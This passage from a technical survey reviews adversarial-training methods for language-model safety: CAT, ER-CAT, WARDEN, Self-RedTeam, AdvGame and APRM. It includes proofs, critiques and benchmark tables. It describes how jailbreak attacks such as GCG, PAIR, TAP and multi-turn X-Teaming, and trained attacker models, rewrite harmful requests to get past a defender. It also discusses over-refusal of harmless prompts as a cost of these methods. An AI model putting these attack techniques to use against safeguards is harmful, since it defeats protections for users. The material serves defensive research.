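The perturbation $\delta^*$ makes the harmful answer as likely as possible while moving each token's embedding by at most $\varepsilon$. The first term trains the model to prefer the safe answer under this perturbation. The second uses ordinary instructions $x_u$ with good answers $y_u$ to keep the model useful, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

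The first term has no lower limit, because the fraction grows without bound as the probability of the harmful answer approaches zero. Training could therefore keep improving this term while making everything else worse, so Fu and Wang cut the loss off at a threshold.

They set $\varepsilon$ to 0.05 per token. SMART's limit allows a length of about 0.0003 per token in BERT, but the two numbers are not strictly comparable because embeddings differ in scale between models.

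### A bound for linear transformers

It is not obvious why resisting shifts that match no text should help against jailbreaks that people can type. Fu and Wang study this in a much simpler setting. A linear transformer, which lacks most of the usual nonlinear functions, reads $N$ solved examples of a regression problem and predicts the answer to a new one. The attacker changes the last $M$ examples by up to $\rho$ each, which stands in for a jailbreak suffix. During training, the opponent shifts the embeddings of the examples by up to $\varepsilon$. They prove that the trained model's error under attack is at most

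$$O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1),$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. If all $d$ singular values equal 1, raising the radius from 1 to 2 cuts the ratio of $\sum_i\sigma_i^4$ to the denominator from $d/2$ to $d/17$.

This calculation holds the embedding matrix fixed, but training changes it. If the singular values doubled along with the radius, the ratio would stay at $d/2$. Miyato and colleagues fixed the scale of their embeddings to prevent this. The theorem also assumes a particular initialisation, an embedding space with no more dimensions than the input, and training on an upper bound of the adversarial loss.

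Another drawback of a very large radius is that, with the matrix fixed, the model's prediction in Fu and Wang's formula shrinks towards zero as $\varepsilon$ grows. No attack can change a prediction that is always zero, so the model becomes robust in the same way as a chat model that refuses everything.

The bound also provides little information about the radius used in their experiments, $\varepsilon = 0.05$, because $\varepsilon^4$ is only 0.00000625. A random matrix the size of Llama 2 7B's embedding matrix, with entries of standard deviation 0.02, would have a smallest singular value of about 2.3. Adding $\varepsilon^4$ would then change the denominator by about one part in four million. The bound omits constants that could affect this comparison, but it is still better read as a qualitative argument.

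Fu and Wang infer from the bound that singular values should be neither too large nor too small, so their method, ER-CAT, adds the variance of the singular values to the loss as a penalty. They tested it with 100 harmful requests, with five attempts at each. Each cell below gives, in percent, the attack success rates of GCG (a gradient-guided suffix search) and PAIR (rewording by a language model), followed by the win rate against an old OpenAI model.

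| Model | Before training | CAT | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6 / 64.4 / 76.9 | 12.6 / 7.8 / 36.7 | 16.4 / 16.0 / 65.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6 / 56.0 / 91.0 | 7.4 / 12.2 / 15.8 | 7.6 / 16.2 / 29.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0 / 24.2 / 86.7 | 23.6 / 13.4 / 67.5 | 15.6 / 4.6 / 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2 / 41.8 / 86.0 | 3.4 / 5.0 / 45.7 | 2.4 / 3.8 / 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2 / 46.2 / 91.1 | 20.6 / 15.2 / 77.1 | 16.8 / 13.6 / 74.1 |
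| Gemma 2B | 41.8 / 21.0 / 64.0 | 18.0 / 4.4 / 41.8 | 16.0 / 3.6 / 40.4 |

Training on embedding perturbations clearly protects these models against attacks on real text, much more than it protected the classifiers and reward models in the previous section. But Mistral's win rate fell from 91.0% to 15.8% with CAT, and we can't tell from the win rate how much of this drop comes from refusals and how much from worse answers.

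Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT gives a better trade-off. It keeps far more usefulness on Vicuna and Mistral, but they also set $\alpha$ to 0.1 for ER-CAT and 0.5 for CAT. The lower weight on the adversarial term could have this effect even without the penalty on singular values, and running CAT with $\alpha=0.1$ would show whether it does. On Llama 3.1, ER-CAT lost another 16 points of win rate and gained about one point against each of the two attacks.

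### Concentrating on the hardest examples

CAT gives every harmful request equal weight. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) lets the opponent choose the weights too. Its method, WARDEN, minimises the highest weighted-average loss over all distributions on the training examples that stay within a set Kullback–Leibler divergence of equal weights. The worst-case distribution gives example $i$, with loss $L_i$, a weight proportional to $e^{L_i/s}$. These weights have the same exponential form as the mirror-descent step in the section on MAT, with training examples in place of strategies.

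Suppose four requests have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 3. With $s=10$, the request with loss 3 gets 29% of the weight, close to an equal share of 25%, and with $s=1$ it gets 71%. WARDEN either learns $s$ along with the model or solves for the best value at every step.

The next table shows results for the second version. Attack success is an average over four kinds of attack on 40 HarmBench requests, and the last column gives the score on 40 simple harmless queries. CAPO is related to CAT, but it keeps the model close to its original behaviour instead of using ordinary instructions.

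| Model | Training | Attack success (%) | Harmless queries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | none | 85.0 | 100 |
| | CAT | 10.0 | 100 |
| | CAT with WARDEN | 5.8 | 95 |
| | CAPO | 44.1 | 97.5 |
| | CAPO with WARDEN | 20.6 | 95 |
| Zephyr 7B | CAPO | 22.6 | 97.5 |
| | CAPO with WARDEN | 12.1 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | none | 5.0 | 100 |
| | CAT | 6.3 | 100 |
| | CAT with WARDEN | 4.5 | 100 |

CAPO's gain on Mistral is large, with little loss on harmless queries. On Zephyr, the same combination halved the harmless-query score. With the learned version of $s$, the attack success rate against Llama 3 fell to zero, but the model's harmless-query score fell to 65%. Zhang and colleagues discuss the Llama result as the main exception to their findings, but not the worse result for Zephyr.

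Smaller differences are hard to interpret because two runs of CAT differed by more than WARDEN's gain in the last two rows. The CAT model that Zhang and colleagues trained from Llama 3 was slightly easier to attack than the original Llama 3, while the version that CAT's developers released had an attack success rate of 1.3%.

### Sampling text is a mixed strategy

A classifier with fixed parameters plays a pure strategy, but a chat model usually samples each token from a probability distribution, so a single parameter vector defines a mixed strategy over answers. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) uses "mixed strategy" in this sense and distinguishes these strategies from the model's weights.

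A finite vocabulary and a maximum length allow only finitely many prompts and answers, so Nash's theorem guarantees a mixed equilibrium. However, a given network may be unable to represent or learn it.

The defender also may not need to randomise, because it reads the prompt before answering. If the prompt alone determines how good each answer is, always giving the best answer scores at least as well as any mixture of answers. Randomising can help only if the attacker can turn a harmful request and a harmless one into the same prompt, just as it helps a classifier only where examples with different labels can overlap.

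Retrying a prompt works against a model that samples its answers, as it does against a mixture of classifiers. If the model gives a harmful answer to some prompt 1% of the time, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one. Liu and colleagues sample answers during training but always take the most likely token in their safety benchmarks. Their benchmark scores therefore describe a pure strategy and can miss harmful answers that sampling would rarely produce.

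### Self-RedTeam: one model in both roles

Liu and colleagues train a single model to play attacker and defender by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with high rewards more likely. A round of their method, Self-RedTeam, works like this:

1. The model receives a harmful or harmless request and, as attacker, rewrites it to mislead the defender without changing its intent.
2. The same model, as defender, answers the new prompt. Each role reasons privately before writing its text.
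3. A judge model labels the prompt as harmful or harmless, the answer as harmful or harmless, and the answer as a refusal or not.
4. Both roles receive their rewards, and training updates the shared parameters.

The payoff has one part for harmfulness and one for correct refusal. If each is worth 1 point, the main outcomes are:

| Prompt | Answer | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | refusal | +2 | −2 |
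| Harmful | harmless, but no refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | harmful | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | harmless, no refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | refusal | 0 | 0 |

On an even mix of prompts, refusing everything earns an average of 1 point, and ideal behaviour earns 2. The attacker also earns a reward for preserving the intent of the request, and both roles earn one for using the right format. These extra rewards are not zero-sum.

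Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium, the defender's answer to every prompt is safe according to the judge. The proof assumes that unsafe answers score −1, safe ones score at least zero, and refusing is always safe. If the defender answered some prompt unsafely, the attacker could send that prompt every time, and the defender would score −1. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, so this would not be an equilibrium.

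Liu and colleagues point out that the theorem describes an equilibrium but does not guarantee that training reaches one. The proof also assumes that the defender always gives the same answer to a given prompt. If the model samples its answers, the proof limits only the average score. A model could answer some prompt unsafely 10% of the time and score 0.5 otherwise, for an average of 0.35, and this can be part of an equilibrium if another prompt gives the attacker a higher score. *MAGIC* (2026) closes this gap by requiring a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender gives a best reply to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Any answer the defender might sample must then be a best reply, so it scores at least as well as a refusal.

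Liu and colleagues restate the game with constraints to connect the theorem with the rewards used in training. One constraint forbids the defender from refusing harmless queries. They write that the theorem applies verbatim to this constrained game, but its proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, which the constraint rules out. The proof would need a different fallback, such as a defender that always recognises harmful prompts and answers all others safely, and the existence of such a defender is a much stronger assumption.

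Their ablation on Qwen2.5 14B compares self-play to training the defender on fixed attack data. "Ordinary examples" are harmless prompts paired with the original model's answers. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, HarmBench | Harmless answered, WildJailbreak | Harmless answered, XSTest | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2 | 13.1 | 99.2 | 95.6 | 36.9 |
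| Fixed attacks | 51.4 | 8.3 | 98.3 | 96.8 | 22.5 |
| Self-play | 27.2 | 4.6 | 95.5 | 97.1 | 21.0 |
| Fixed attacks, ordinary examples | 50.5 | 8.4 | 98.8 | 96.9 | 35.5 |
| Self-play, ordinary examples | 37.2 | 6.4 | 96.9 | 96.3 | 38.1 |

Training with self-play protected the model better than training on fixed attacks, with few additional refusals. Without ordinary examples in the training data, the win rate fell by almost 16 points, probably because the payoffs don't depend on the quality of the reply. A nonsensical reply to a harmless prompt earns the full +2. Adding ordinary examples restored the win rate but removed some of the protection.

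These benchmarks use fixed prompts. Self-play with ordinary examples also reduced the success rate of PAIR, an attack that adapts to the model, from 21.8% to 10.8%. It was less effective against X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns. Success rates on the three Qwen models fell only from 76–88% to 62–80%. The game has only one turn, so the theorem doesn't cover multi-turn attacks either.

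### AdvGame: separate models with different goals

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object to both main choices in Self-RedTeam. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks cannot be a safe defender, so their method, AdvGame, trains two models with separate parameters. They also reject the zero-sum payoff, as Robey and colleagues did for classifiers, but for a different reason. If the attacker gains whenever the defender loses, it can win by making the defender write gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal of a harmful request.

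AdvGame instead rewards the attacker for making the defender mistake one kind of request for the other:

| Original request | Defender's goal | Attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | turn the request down and offer safe, related information | a compliant answer |
| Harmless | a compliant answer | make the defender turn the request down |

The judge picks the better of two outputs, because language models compare outputs more reliably than they score them. It compares two answers to the same prompt when training the defender, and two prompts along with the defender's answers when training the attacker. Training then makes the preferred output more likely relative to the other, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Each model generates its outputs using a running average of its past parameters rather than its latest ones.

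Paulus and colleagues show that the idealised game has a unique equilibrium. In it, the defender's policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, $R$ is the reward implied by the judge's preferences and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, which they set to 0.1. This is a mixed strategy that never quite excludes an answer the original model could give. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer half the time and the judge prefers the safe one in 62% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.5. The equilibrium policy still gives the harmful answer 0.7% of the time. If the judge prefers the safe answer 95% of the time, the chance is negligible.

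The uniqueness argument assumes that each policy can set the probability of every text independently, which a neural network cannot do. It also lets the defender's policy depend on the original request and on whether that request was harmful, but the real defender receives only the rewritten prompt. If a harmful and a harmless request can lead to the same prompt, the defender's best response depends on how often the attacker sends that prompt for each, and the argument no longer applies.

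The results below use the same evaluation for all methods. The first three columns give attack success rates, and the next two give the share of harmless prompts answered. Arena-Hard is another test of usefulness.

| Model and training | HarmBench | PAIR | GCG | WildJailbreak, harmless | XSTest, harmless | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 31.6 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 100.0 | 82.4 | 55.5 |
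| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 37.2 | 23.4 | 98.4 | 82.8 | 52.2 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 7.2 | 25.3 | 94.4 | 81.2 | 61.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 25.0 | 42.5 | 42.8 | 98.8 | 84.4 | 33.6 |
| Self-RedTeam | 14.9 | 23.7 | 25.3 | 72.8 | 75.6 | 13.6 |
| AdvGame | 7.4 | 9.1 | 24.4 | 69.9 | 88.0 | 41.0 |

AdvGame is much more robust than Self-RedTeam against readable attacks such as PAIR, and about as robust against GCG, whose suffixes are usually unreadable. Its usefulness scores are good, but the Llama model fails to answer 30% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, up from 1%. On XSTest, which also measures needless refusal, the same model answers slightly more prompts than before.

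The comparison favours AdvGame in some respects. Each AdvGame run could use up to 768 GPU-hours (16 GPUs for 48 hours), while Liu and colleagues used 8 to 16 GPU-hours on the same hardware. Paulus and colleagues also trained their own Llama version of Self-RedTeam, which answered 72.8% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, whereas Liu and colleagues report 93.6% for theirs. The two groups used different judges, but their scores for the original Llama differ by only 0.4 points, so the judges probably do not explain the gap. The retrained baseline may be a worse run.

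The ablations on Qwen help to show which parts of AdvGame matter. The first three columns are attack success rates.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN (fixed human-written jailbreaks) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 61.3 |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 61.8 |
| Judge scores answers one at a time | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 | 56.3 |
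| No running average | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 | 60.6 |

Training against an attacker that never improves worsens AdvGame's scores by 0.4 points on HarmBench and 8.1 on WildJailbreak. Scoring answers one at a time, or generating text with the latest parameters, worsens them far more. Most of AdvGame's advantage therefore seems to come from how it judges and generates text, and a smaller part from the attacker adapting.

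The table has no zero-sum version of AdvGame. The closest substitute is a variant that uses numerical scores and a training algorithm similar to Self-RedTeam's, but keeps separate models and different goals. Attacks on this variant succeeded 14.9% of the time on HarmBench and 22.3% on WildJailbreak, compared with 16.8% and 41.1% for Self-RedTeam. The separate models and different goals may explain the improvement on WildJailbreak, but the judge and the amount of computation also differ.

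### A game for checking mathematical reasoning

Adversarial training is also useful for tasks that don't involve refusals. A process reward model checks a solution step by step and can help a solver choose its next step. In Juneja and colleagues' game, APRM, a generator rewrites a correct step to introduce an error, and the reward model judges whether the rewritten step is correct. The reward model earns +1 for a correct judgment and −1 for a wrong one. The generator earns +1 for an error that the reward model accepts, 0 for one it detects, and −1 if the step is still correct. The two payoffs do not have a constant sum, so the game is not zero-sum.

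An automatic check against the reference solution determines whether a step is really wrong. Half of the reward model's training data consists of correct steps. The other half comes from both current and past versions of the generator, so that the reward model does not forget earlier kinds of error.

Juneja and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists in mixed strategies. They also argue that training converges to it, because penalties make each player's objective strongly concave in its own policy. But strong concavity of this kind does not guarantee convergence in a general-sum game. For example, if one player chooses $x$ to maximise $xy-0.05x^2$ and the other chooses $y$ to maximise $xy-0.05y^2$, both objectives are strongly concave in the player's own number, but gradient ascent from $x=y=1$ sends both numbers to infinity. This could not happen in a zero-sum game, where the two $xy$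 terms would have opposite signs. Juneja and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not claim to find the equilibrium.

They report that APRM raises solvers' accuracy by an average of 3.4 percentage points over ReST-MCTS, the best competing reward model, across five mathematics benchmarks and four solvers. The unweighted average gain calculated from the individual scores is 2.3 points. Some of the printed averages cannot be right. For Gemma 3 27B, the printed averages for APRM and ReST-MCTS differ by 12.6 points, which no weighting of the benchmarks could produce because the largest difference on any benchmark is 6.4 points.

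APRM also worked well as a training signal. Gemma 3 12B reached 86.8% on the MATH500 benchmark after reinforcement learning with APRM, compared with 83.0% with ReST-MCTS and 80.0% when the reward depended only on the final answer.

### How close the players are to equilibrium

One can test for equilibrium on the attacker's side by freezing the final defender, training a new attacker against it, and checking whether the new attacker does better than the old one. The main experiments on Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and APRM include no such test. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) has a mode that trains only the attacker, which would suit this test, but uses that mode to prepare the attacker before joint training.

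Other attacks provide a partial check. AdvGame's own attacker, with ten attempts per request, succeeded against the final Qwen defender 11.3% of the time. Neither of the other readable attacks did better: PAIR succeeded 7.2% of the time and TAP, a similar method, 10.0%. GCG reached 25.3%, so an attacker free to use unreadable text could gain a lot by changing strategy. PAIR, TAP and GCG all follow fixed procedures, and an attacker trained specifically against this defender might do better.

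Training can also cycle, as in matching pennies. *DACE* (2026) describes two ways joint training drifts from equilibrium. The attacker may settle on a few successful attacks, and the defender may forget how to resist earlier ones. To detect forgetting, *DACE* reruns old attacks on the current defender and measures how much their success rate has risen.

Results from November 2026 suggest that joint training can end far from a safe equilibrium. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) describes experiments in which the attacker updates twice for every defender update. The defender learns to prefer a short refusal to each harmful answer the attacks have elicited. A companion paper, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), follows the training over 12 rounds. From round 8 on, the defender preferred the refusal in every training pair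 checked. Yet in the last two rounds, 57% to 65% of new attacks succeeded, about as many as against a defender that had received no training (51% to 67%). These figures come from a single random seed.
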